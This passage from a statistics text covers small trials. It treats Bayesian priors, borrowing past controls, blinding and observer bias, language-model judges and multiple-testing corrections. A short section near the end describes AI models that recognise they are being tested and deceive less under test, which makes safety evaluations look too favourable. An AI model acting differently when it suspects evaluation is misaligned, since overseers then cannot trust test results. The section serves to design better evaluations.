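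Suppose a trial with ten people per group finds a difference of 1.0 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.45. If the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, the posterior is one too. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean $m$ and the observed difference $d$:

$$\frac{m/s^2 + d/\text{SE}^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\text{SE}^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The standard deviation of the posterior is one divided by the square root of the denominator.

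A nearly flat prior has such a large $s$ that it gets almost no weight. The estimate stays at 1.0, and the probability that the effect is positive is about 99%. The 95% *credible interval* runs from 0.12 to 1.88. Given the data, the model and the prior, the true effect lies in this interval with 95% probability.

A *sceptical prior* gives very large effects a low probability. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35 would suit a field where most treatments do little, because it puts 95% probability on effects between about −0.7 and 0.7. This prior has a weight of 8.2 and the data a weight of 4.9, so the estimate shrinks to 0.38, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.92. The probability of a positive effect is about 91%.

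This prior contains as much information as a trial with 16 people per group that found no difference, so it outweighs the real trial, which had ten people per group. Statisticians call this equivalent size the prior's *effective sample size*. If the real trial had found the same difference with a hundred people per group, the estimate would be 0.86.

Shrinking the estimate corrects the exaggeration in significant results from small trials. If the true effects in a field are spread out like this prior, trials with an observed difference of 1.0 have an average true effect of 0.38. However, it is hard to know how the true effects are spread.

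### Four recoveries against one

For recovery rates, researchers usually choose a *beta* prior, written Beta(a, b). It works like a previous group in which *a* people recovered and *b* didn't, so researchers add the new results to those numbers. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), four recoveries out of five on the sleep course give Beta(5, 2), and one out of five with the leaflet gives Beta(2, 5). A computer can estimate the probability that the course has the higher recovery rate by drawing pairs of rates from these two distributions and counting how often the course's rate is higher. The exact probability is 96%.

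| Prior for each group | Equivalent earlier group | Estimated difference | Probability that the course has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as Jeffreys | 1 person, "half" recovered | 50 points | 97% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 2 people, 1 recovered | 43 points | 96% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 10 people, 5 recovered | 20 points | 87% |

Fisher's exact test gave the observed difference of 60 percentage points a p-value of 0.21, but a reader who sees only "96% probability" might think the evidence is much stronger. The two results differ partly because Fisher's test is cautious and two-sided, but also because the uniform prior makes huge differences between treatments quite likely before any data are seen. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, calculate that the uniform prior gives the difference in rates a standard deviation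 of 41 points, whereas drugs that reach late-stage trials typically change absolute risks by a few points. They also claim that the Jeffreys prior puts most of its weight on differences near 100 points. This is wrong, because that prior makes differences near zero the most likely, but its standard deviation is even larger, at 50 points. Even the Beta(5, 5) prior is fairly loose, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

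### Sharing information across tasks, subgroups and trials

A *hierarchical model* estimates several related effects together, so that each estimate draws on the others. Suppose an uplift trial measures the effect of AI access on four laboratory tasks, with different participants for each task. The estimates are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0 standard deviations, with an average of 0.4, and each has a standard error (SE) of 0.45. The model assumes that the four true effects come from one bell curve with standard deviation τ. It moves each estimate towards the average, leaving a fraction τ²/(τ² + SE²) of the original distance between them.

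| Assumed τ | Estimate, first task | Estimate, fourth task | Probability that AI helps on the fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical effects) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 69% |
| No sharing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |

The participants who did the fourth task showed no benefit, yet the probability that AI helps with it ranges from 50% to 96%, depending on how alike the researchers assume the tasks to be. The data can't show how alike they are. The four estimates vary no more than they would by chance if the true effects were identical, but they would also be this similar about a quarter of the time if τ were 0.5. Researchers usually give τ a prior, which has a large influence when there are only four tasks. FDA warns that when the data contain little information about a parameter, supposedly neutral priors may give weight to values known to be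 unlikely and change the estimates considerably.

The model also assumes that the effects are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect a larger effect on one task than on another. FDA's example of a violation is a cancer drug that attacks a particular molecule and so should work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule. Similarly, if researchers expect AI to help more with analysing data than with pipetting, they should include that expectation in the model and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

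Researchers have used hierarchical models to estimate the effect of the diabetes drug liraglutide in four regions of the world, and to pool the tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial of people using AI. The Institute of Medicine suggests using these models to combine a series of small trials, such as one on each of several space missions, but notes that the series needs more people in total than a single large trial. *Basket trials*, which test one drug in several related diseases, can gain power by sharing information between the diseases. However, *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) cautions that most methods for doing so aren't designed to control false positives, and that a standard correction for multiple tests may be better where control must be strict.

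### Borrowing past control groups

If forty people received the same leaflet in an earlier trial, the sleep researchers could add them to their own control group. Suppose the new trial has ten people per group, and the researchers claim a benefit if the posterior probability of one is above 97.5%. The table shows how often they would be right and wrong if they treated the forty past controls exactly like their own (assuming they know the standard deviation of the outcome).

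| New controls compared with past controls | False positive rate | Power for an effect of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 2.5% | 61% |
| Same average outcome | 1.8% | 84% |
| Half a standard deviation better | 19% | 99% |
| One standard deviation better | 65% | over 99% |
| Half a standard deviation worse | under 0.1% | 40% |

When past and new controls agree, borrowing raises power and reduces false positives. But if people now sleep better than they did during the earlier trial, whatever treatment they get, the past controls make the leaflet look worse than it is, so the course seems more effective than it is. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) shows that the false positive rate can approach 100% as the difference between past and new controls grows.

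Researchers can guard against differences between past and new controls by giving the past data less weight. A *power prior* reduces that weight by a fixed factor. Suppose the new controls do half a standard deviation better than the past ones. Counting each past control as a quarter of a new one produces false positives in 7.5% of trials, compared with 19% at full weight. But power falls from 84% to 75% when the past and new controls agree.

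*Dynamic* methods reduce the weight of the past data only if the new data conflict with them. A mixture prior might start with a 50% probability that the past controls are relevant, and use a vague prior in case they aren't. If the ten new controls have the same average as the past ones, the probability of relevance rises to 75%, and if the averages differ by a full standard deviation, it drops to 8%. But if they differ by half a standard deviation, it is still 55%, although a true difference that large could cause many false positives. Ten people are too few to reveal a moderate conflict, so dynamic methods offer the least protection in the trials where borrowing is most needed. Calderazzo and colleagues propose a method that limits borrowing so that the false positive rate can't exceed a maximum chosen in advance.

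Past control groups are likely to go out of date quickly in uplift trials. For example, a control group working "without AI" in 2022 used search engines that didn't yet generate answers. Training runs are better suited to borrowing past results, because a lab can keep the code, data and settings of its earlier baseline runs and repeat a few to check that nothing has changed.

### Whether the prior decides the result

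Supporters of Bayesian methods argue that interpreting a small trial always requires prior knowledge, and that it is better to state this knowledge openly. Doctors already know a lot about which effects are plausible, and an analysis that ignores this often gives estimates they don't believe. Sokolova and colleagues add that, with a suitable prior, a few patients can be enough for a strong conclusion.

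Sokolova and colleagues use the example of a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs in newborn babies. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the only baby on standard treatment died. With uniform priors, the probability that ECMO has the higher survival rate is 99%, and they report that the conclusion holds for all the priors they tried. The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on one baby's outcome. If the baby on standard treatment had survived, the probability would have been 86%. In their simulations, the designs that maximise expected benefit need only 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but they have substantially lower power.

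Critics object that the prior can determine the conclusion when data are scarce. Parmar and colleagues point out that if researchers choose a Bayesian design only because they can't recruit enough patients, much of the information has to come from the prior. They consider Bayesian designs appropriate mainly for very rare diseases.

The other objection concerns false positives. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) proposes comparing a test that borrows past data with an ordinary test that has the same false positive rate. If the new controls in the sleep trial might be up to half a standard deviation better than the past ones, borrowing has a false positive rate of up to 19%. An ordinary test with a 19% false positive rate would have 91% power without any past data, compared with 84% for borrowing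 when the past and new controls agree. By this standard, borrowing has no advantage over accepting weaker evidence from an ordinary test.

Supporters can reply that the ordinary test would always have a 19% false positive rate, while borrowing has that rate only if the old and new controls conflict. If there is a 90% chance that the controls agree and a 10% chance that the new ones are half a standard deviation better, the average false positive rate is 3.5%. That is a fair reply, but the 90% is itself a prior that someone has to justify. Whether to borrow therefore depends on how much researchers already know about the earlier patients, because a small trial can't provide that knowledge.

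### Three requirements for a credible Bayesian analysis

Researchers can answer much of the criticism by justifying the prior in advance, reporting the results under several priors and checking error rates by simulation. They should put the justification in the registered plan, along with the evidence for and against an effect and the reasons for leaving out any earlier study. If possible, they should decide how to borrow information from earlier trials before they know those trials' results.

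Reporting results under several priors shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. Researchers can also calculate how sceptical a prior has to be to overturn the claim. In the example with a difference of 1.0, the probability of a positive effect stays above 97.5% only if a prior centred on zero has a standard deviation above 0.84. Before the trial, someone with that prior would have seen a one in three chance of an effect larger than 0.84 standard deviations in either direction. Few people would think such a large effect that likely for a sleep course, so this trial alone shouldn't convince them.

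The table shows how the 97.5% rule would perform over many simulated trials with ten people per group. The sceptical prior is centred on 0 and the optimistic prior on 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.35.

| Prior | Difference needed for a claim | Claim if the difference is 1.0? | False positive rate | Power for a true effect of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.88 | Yes | 2.5% | 60% |
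| Sceptical | 1.44 | No | 0.07% | 17% |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | Yes | 9% | 81% |

For these simple priors, a formula gives the same figures as simulation. Simulation becomes necessary when the model is hierarchical or uses dynamic borrowing. It should include cases where the prior is wrong, because assuming the prior is right makes almost any design look good.

### What regulators accept

FDA published its draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026, and *bayprior* (2026), a paper on software for checking priors, still cited it as a draft in September. The guidance isn't binding, but it allows Bayesian methods for the main analysis of trials meant to show that a drug works. Companies can set the required posterior probability so that the false positive rate stays at the usual one-sided 2.5%. If FDA agrees, companies can instead use the posterior probability itself, or a rule that weighs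 the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. They then have to show how often the design reaches correct conclusions under a range of plausible priors.

FDA advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows. That rate is calculated assuming the treatment has no effect, which FDA considers inconsistent with a prior that assumes an effect. It wants companies to report the prior's effective sample size, simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, and show how the results change with less borrowing. FDA says that in trials on children, adult results used at full weight would often meet the criteria for success before any child enrolled, so companies will often need to give them less weight. FDA describes sceptical priors as an option that has not been standard practice, while *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian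 Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, recommends using sceptical or robust priors routinely.

Borrowing has a precedent in Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat gut infections. The main analysis of its final trial included data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has said less. Its *Guideline on Clinical Trials in Small Populations* (2006) has one short paragraph on the subject, which says that Bayesian methods may help with small datasets, notes that prior beliefs often cause concern in drug regulation, and asks for results under a variety of reasonable priors. This first version is still current. EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) says it is unclear when the agency will accept Bayesian methods in confirmatory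 trials. It also leaves open what to do when borrowing means that a trial can't control its false positive rate. EMA plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

Companies can't yet assume that FDA and EMA will both accept the same Bayesian analysis. At EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), participants discussed a case in which FDA had accepted a Bayesian result and EMA had not.

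## Outcomes recorded by people who know the assignment

Bayesian analyses, like ordinary tests and intervals, assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. In many small trials, someone has to judge whether a patient has recovered or how good a student's plan is. If that person knows who received which treatment, their judgement may be biased towards the result they expect. *Blinding*, or masking, means withholding the assignment from people who could influence the result.

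### Participants, assessors and analysts

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven groups that researchers can blind, including pharmacists and the people who write up the trial. In a small trial, the main groups to blind are participants, assessors and analysts.

Participants who know their treatment may change what they do as well as what they report. In the sleep trial, someone disappointed to get the leaflet might buy sleeping pills, which would make the course look less effective, or she might leave the trial. Monaghan and colleagues cite a review in which people who knew they were in the control group dropped out more often than those who knew they were getting the treatment. Therapists and doctors can cause similar differences by giving one group more attention or extra treatment. This problem, called *performance bias*, changes the outcome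 itself, so careful grading afterwards can't remove it.

Assessors can introduce *detection bias*, a difference in how they measure or judge the two groups. An interviewer might decide that a woman who sleeps six hours has recovered if she took the course, but not if she got the leaflet. When people report their own sleep, they are the assessors, so hiding the assignment from the interviewer doesn't reduce any bias in their diaries.

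Analysts influence the result through their choices about exclusions, adjustments and missing values. In the sleep trial, leaving out one poor sleeper lowered the p-value from 0.17 to 0.04.

Readers can't tell from the label "double-blind" which of these people knew the assignment. According to Monaghan and colleagues, researchers who had used the label gave it 15 different meanings in a survey, and most thought their own was the usual one. Under the 2010 version of CONSORT, authors were to drop the label and state exactly who didn't know what. In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015) reviewed trials from four leading medical journals and found 125 in which some of the people involved knew the assignment and somebody had to assess the outcome. Only 26% of these trials reported blinded assessment, and 51% gave no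 information about it.

### Two assessors for the same patients

The most direct way to measure detection bias is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials that did this, with 4,391 patients in total. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure from both sets of judgements and divided the unblinded one by the blinded one. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better than the blinded assessors did.

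The average ratio was 0.64. Suppose a treatment is useless and half the patients in each group fail to heal. At this ratio, unblinded assessors who recorded the correct failure rate of 50% in the control group would record only 39% in the treated group.

Unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among the controls and 35% fewer among the treated patients. In the median trial with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients. Reclassifying just 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the bias from the median trial.

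The same group found a similar bias for outcomes measured on a scale. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* (2013), unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016), a review of 24 studies of how trial design affects results, reports a ratio of hazard ratios of 0.73 for the time until an event.

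The trials behind these averages differed widely. In the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. One of the trials that went against the average compared a new oral drug for an eye infection with an intravenous version of the same substance, and the unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous version, which was the control. The bias probably favours whichever treatment the assessors believe is better, which needn't be the new one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average to correct the result of another trial.

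Participants' knowledge may matter more. Page and colleagues report a study of trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded part or an otherwise identical unblinded part. The benefits patients reported were 0.56 standard deviations larger without blinding. The difference was 0.67 in trials of treatments other than drugs and close to zero in drug trials. Some of this difference may be real relief caused by patients' expectations, which the comparison can't separate from a tendency to report what the researchers hope to hear.

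### Why comparisons between trials give other answers

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most studies of blinding compare different trials of the same treatment. They start from *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of such trials, and check whether the unblinded trials found larger effects than the blinded ones.

The largest study to separate the groups of people involved is MetaBLIND, by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They examined 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials and wrote to trial authors when the reports were unclear. On average, they found no effect of blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later reviewed 47 studies and concluded that unblinded assessors probably do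 exaggerate benefits. The table shows the main estimates for assessors and yes-or-no outcomes. (MetaBLIND also includes some measured outcomes, converted to odds ratios.)

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, 21 trials (2012) | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Same patients, three studies pooled (2023) | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Different trials, four studies pooled, objective and subjective outcomes (2016) | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
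| Different trials, MetaBLIND, subjective outcomes (2020) | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Different trials, twelve studies pooled (2023) | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |

The mixture of outcomes partly explains the 2016 estimate, since an assessor's expectations can't change whether a patient has died. But MetaBLIND considered only subjective outcomes in this comparison and still found no evidence of an effect. Even for the most subjective ones, the ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.63.

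Trials with and without blinding also differ in other ways. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. That should make the unblinded trials look more biased, so it can't explain why the researchers found no difference, and adjusting for it changed little. Pitre and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that researchers take more trouble to blind assessors when the risk of bias is high. The unblinded trials would then mostly be those where blinding mattered least. Errors in classifying trials would also hide a difference, and MetaBLIND counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded.

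The ROBES study, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. It used reviewers' existing judgements about 2,443 trials and did not distinguish who knew the assignment. Trials with inadequate or unclear blinding had a ratio of 0.87 overall, and 0.83 for both subjective outcomes and deaths. Biased assessment can't explain the result for deaths, so the unblinded trials must have differed in the care patients received or in some other respect. The bias varied more from trial to trial when outcomes were subjective, which makes it harder to predict.

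Comparisons of the same patients rule out most of these alternative explanations, so they are better evidence that knowing the assignment can change a judgement, but they are less informative about the typical size of the bias. About 70% of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, and trials may use two kinds of assessor because their researchers already suspect a problem. The average bias across medicine is probably smaller than 0.64 suggests. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend continuing to blind trials until someone has repeated their study.

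There is almost no evidence about the effect of blinding analysts. Pitre and colleagues found one study with usable data on blinding statisticians, and its result was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### A bias that stays the same as the trial grows

Suppose a treatment has no effect, but assessors exaggerate its benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. The estimates then centre on 0.23 instead of zero, whatever the size of the trial. With $n$ people per group, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations, so the bias is equal to

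$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{2/n}} = 0.23\sqrt{n/2}$$

standard errors. That is about half a standard error with ten people per group and 2.3 with 200. The table shows how often the trial would find a significant difference at the 5% level. The last column uses the bias of 0.56 found for patients who knew their treatment.

| People per group | Standard error | False positives, bias of 0.23 | False positives, bias of 0.56 |
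|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 8% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 21% | 79% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 63% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | over 99% | over 99% |

With ten people per group, a bias of 0.23 raises the false positive rate only from 5% to about 8%, because chance error is so much larger than the bias. Blinding is still worthwhile in a small trial, because pooling the trial with others reduces the chance error but not the bias. If seven trials of this size all have this bias, the pooled result will be a false positive about 27% of the time.

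### When one judgement decides the result

A different problem in small trials with yes-or-no outcomes is that a single judgement can change the p-value substantially. Suppose eight of ten people recover on the sleep course and two of ten with the leaflet. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.023. If the assessor had judged that one of those eight had not recovered, the p-value would be 0.070.

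That one person is 5% of the trial. If assessors disagreed about 22% of patients, as in the median trial above, four or five of these twenty people would be borderline cases. An assessor who knows the assignment could make the result significant by deciding one of those cases in the course's favour. She could do this honestly, since an assessor who didn't know the assignment might have made the same decision.

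### Remedies in clinical trials

Researchers can sometimes choose an outcome that needs no judgement, such as death or a reading from an automatic instrument. Outcomes that seem objective may still depend on someone's opinion. A doctor has to interpret a heart trace, and someone has to decide whether a patient needs surgery. An objective outcome can also miss what matters. A wristband that records movement doesn't measure how rested people feel, so the sleep researchers might use both the wristband and the diary and name one as the primary outcome.

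Drug trials can blind participants by using identical capsules, and the placebo sometimes imitates the drug's side effects. Blinding the person who delivers the treatment is harder, but Monaghan and colleagues describe a trial of heat treatment for back pain in which surgeons inserted a catheter in every patient. An independent technician then connected the catheter to a generator and either delivered the heat or didn't.

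If participants and doctors must know the treatment, someone who doesn't know it can still assess the outcome. In the trials that Kahan and colleagues reviewed, independent assessors were blinded 71% of the time, compared with 24% for doctors and other carers and 5% for participants. Researchers can send photographs or recordings to assessors who never meet the patients. The researchers should first remove dates and other clues and mix the two groups, because an assessor who receives all the treated patients' material in one batch may notice that those patients have something in common.

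An independent committee helps less if it reviews only the cases that unblinded doctors have reported. It can reject a doubtful relapse, but it never sees a relapse that a doctor overlooked in a treated patient. The committee should therefore judge every participant, or at least cases selected without regard to the doctors' opinions. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also advise against checking the unblinded judgements with a blinded assessment of only a small subsample, because such a check has too little power to find a bias.

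Two graders who work separately show how much the outcome depends on judgement. Researchers often report agreement as *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on 78% of people and each says that half have recovered, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.56. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because two graders who both know the assignment may share the same expectations. Averaging their scores reduces their individual errors, but not an error they have in common.

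To blind the analysts, a colleague can replace the treatment names with "A" and "B". The analysts then decide on exclusions, run the planned analysis and write down what they would conclude if A were the treatment and if B were. The colleague reveals the names only after they have done this. The blinding works poorly if side effects or missing sessions reveal which group is which, so the analysts should decide on exclusions before they see the outcomes.

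Researchers sometimes ask participants or assessors to guess the assignment, to check whether the blinding worked. The answers are hard to interpret because, if the treatment works, people who improve may correctly guess that they received it even though nobody revealed the assignment. For this reason, CONSORT dropped its request for such tests in 2010.

### How much bias would erase the result

When blinding is impossible or has failed, researchers can calculate how large a bias would have to be to change the conclusion. If the bias adds $b$ to the estimate, they can correct for it by subtracting $b$ from the estimate and from both ends of its confidence interval. The result stops being statistically significant when $b$ reaches the end of the interval nearest to zero, and the corrected estimate is zero when $b$ equals the original estimate.

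For a difference of 1.0 standard deviations with ten people per group, the t-interval runs from 0.06 to 1.94. The result's significance is fragile, because a bias of 0.06, about a quarter of the average that Hróbjartsson's group found, would remove it. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it would have to be 1.0, which is a lot even for a committed assessor. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers can count how many judgements would have to change to make the result non-significant. In the example of eight recoveries against two, changing one judgement would be enough.

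Nobody knows the exact bias in a particular trial, so the researchers should try a range of values. They could also treat the bias as uncertain, in the same way as the Bayesian analyses described earlier. If they think it is about 0.23, give or take a standard deviation $s$, they subtract 0.23 from the estimate and use a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2/n + s^2}.$$

When $s$ is 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.49 with ten people per group, but from 0.10 to 0.22 with 200 per group. It can't fall below 0.2, however many people the researchers recruit. Beyond a certain sample size, money is better spent on blinding the assessors than on recruiting more participants.

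### People who know they have AI help

Participants in an uplift trial can see whether they have an AI model, and no placebo can imitate one. Researchers could give the control group an older or weaker model without telling participants which model they have, but the trial would then measure the difference between two models instead of the effect of having one.

When participants know their assignment, their own opinions are a poor primary outcome. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time on tasks that had taken longer. Timed tasks and independent grading solve that problem, but people who are disappointed with their group may still work less hard. Equal pay for equal performance should help, and offering the control group access to the model after the trial might too. Researchers can also record how long everyone works to check for differences in effort, rather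 than to adjust for them.

### Graders who recognise AI-written text

Experts can score the biology students' plans without seeing names or group labels, but the text may still reveal the group. If many plans from the AI group have similar headings and phrases, a grader will soon recognise them. The resulting bias could raise or lower that group's scores, since one expert may find the text impressive and another may mark it down because she dislikes AI.

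Researchers can use shuffling and independent grading, as in medicine, but they also have to disguise the writing style. They can ask all students to fill in the same short form, with a word limit for each answer, and have experts check specific points, such as whether the plan includes the right temperature. Alternatively, someone outside the study can rewrite every plan in a uniform style. Rewriting can correct mistakes or introduce new ones, so a second person should compare the versions.

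Asking graders to guess which plans came from the AI group has the same weakness as in medicine. A grader who identifies 24 of the 30 plans correctly probably wasn't just lucky, since random guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand times, but she may have assumed that the good plans came from the AI group. A better check is to write the same plan in two styles and give each version to different graders. If the version that looks AI-written scores higher on average, the difference estimates the bias, and the researchers can use it in the calculation above.

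### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model as the judge because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and text that resembles their own output. When they compare two answers, the order in which the answers appear can also affect the result. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove a bias that depends on style.

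When a judge favours one model, collecting more judgements makes a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks the one from its own model family in 55% of comparisons. A test for a difference between the models would give a false positive about 14% of the time with 100 comparisons, and about 88% of the time with 1,000.

Researchers can easily counter some of these preferences by presenting each pair of answers in both orders, limiting the length of answers, and choosing a judge that isn't related to either model. Using several judges helps only if their preferences differ. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests, may not need a judge. Their results are the closest equivalent to an objective outcome in medicine.

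Where a judge is necessary, blinded people should grade a random sample of the same answers. The researchers should compare the judge's errors for each model separately, because a judge could agree well with people overall but still be too generous to one model. Suppose they check 50 answers from each model, and the difference between the judge's and the people's pass-or-fail grades has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the estimated bias is then $0.5\sqrt{2/50}$, or 10 percentage points. A check this small would miss most moderate biases. Hróbjartsson and colleagues raise the same objection to small subsamples in medicine.

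### Unequal effort in prompting

An AI model's performance depends partly on the person who writes the prompts and sets up the tools. A researcher who has developed a new method may spend a week improving its prompts but run the rival method with default settings. This is performance bias, as when a doctor gives the treated patients extra care. Blinded graders would correctly find that the new method produced better answers, but part of the improvement would come from the extra work on its prompts.

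Choosing the prompt that scores best on the test problems makes this worse. Suppose a model solves half of all problems with any prompt, and a researcher tries ten prompts on 40 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the ten scores vary independently, the best one will be about 12 points too high on average. The scores will usually differ less than this because all ten prompts are tested on the same problems, but the best one will still be too high on average.

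The plan should therefore give both systems the same number of prompts, working time and computing budget, and the researchers should choose the prompts using a separate set of problems. They could also invite the rival's developers to set up their own system. Another remedy is to divide the work, as with the surgeon and technician, so that one person prepares the prompts and tools without knowing which model will use them and a colleague then connects the models. This works only if both models can use the same set-up. If each needs different prompts to perform well, it is fairer to spend equal effort on each than to give both identical instructions.

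### Models that recognise a test

A model being tested for deception may detect clues that it isn't in ordinary use, such as an implausible company or a file that seems planted. Some models have written in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results will be too favourable.

Models that recognise tests can bias the comparison between two groups of training runs, even if the graders don't know which group is which. Suppose every model deceives in 20% of cases in ordinary use and never when it recognises a test. Models trained without an extra safety stage recognise 20% of test cases, so they deceive in 16% of all test cases. If the extra stage raises recognition to 60%, the measured rate falls to 8%. The stage appears to halve deception, although it has no effect on deception in ordinary use.

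Researchers running a drug trial could use a better placebo, but AI researchers have to make the test harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building it from records of real tasks. They should also estimate how often the models in each group recognise that they are being tested. Searching the written reasoning for mentions of testing will miss cases where a model reacts to clues that it is in a test without writing about them. Researchers can also run every model on versions of the same task that look more or less like a test. If the advantage of the safety stage shrinks as the task becomes more realistic, they shouldn't assume that it will hold in ordinary use.

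## Several outcomes, several groups and repeated looks at the data

Even a trial with perfectly blinded assessors can mislead if its researchers run many tests. In the earlier example of twenty unrelated outcomes, a useless treatment had a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*, where the family is the set of tests that researchers consider together. Testing one outcome repeatedly as the data come in also makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test after each 20% of the participants and stop as soon as the result is significant, a useless treatment appears to work in 14% of trials.

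Outcomes in the same trial are usually related, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every pair of the twenty outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the family-wise error rate falls from 64% to 42%.

The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance for drug companies, counts only errors in the drug's favour. If a trial tests one outcome ("endpoint") at the 0.05 level, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. The chance that it appears beneficial on at least one outcome rises to about 7% with three independent outcomes and about 22% with ten.

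### Five p-values and four corrections

Suppose a larger trial of the sleep course measures five outcomes. The table shows the p-value for each outcome and its threshold under each correction method.

| Outcome | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours slept | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Awakenings | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Time to fall asleep | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
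| Daytime tiredness | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Mood | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Number significant | 4 without correction | 1 | 2 (Holm), 4 (Hochberg) | 4 |

The *Bonferroni* method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of five tests uses a threshold of 0.01. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, however the outcomes are related. At that threshold, only hours slept remains significant. Researchers may also split the 0.05 unequally, for example 0.04 for the most important outcome and 0.0025 for each of the others, if they decide the split in advance.

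The *Holm* method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If that outcome passes, four remain, so the method compares the next smallest p-value with 0.05/4, and so on until an outcome fails. Awakenings now pass, but time to fall asleep fails, so the method stops there. Holm's method needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni's and always finds at least as many effects.

The *Hochberg* method uses the same thresholds as Holm but starts with the largest p-value. Mood fails at 0.05. Tiredness passes at 0.025, so it is significant, as is every outcome with a smaller p-value, including time to fall asleep, which failed under Holm. The method relies on an assumption about how the outcomes are related. FDA says it usually controls the error rate when outcomes are positively correlated, but not always when they are negatively correlated.

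The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false positives among the significant results. It sets each outcome's threshold at 0.01 times its rank, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and accepts that outcome and all those ranked before it. Here it gives the same result as Hochberg's method. If the p-value for tiredness had been 0.035, Hochberg's method would have accepted only the first two outcomes, while Benjamini–Hochberg would still have accepted the first four.

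The difference matters more with many tests. Take again the 100 treatments of which 20 work, each tested with 80% power.

| Correction | Working treatments found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 10 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 0.04 |

Benjamini–Hochberg is a good choice for a lab that screens a hundred ideas and will retest whatever it finds. It is less suitable for deciding about one particular treatment, because the 5% applies to the list as a whole, and the weakest results on the list are more likely than the others to be false.

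### Using the order of the outcomes or their correlation

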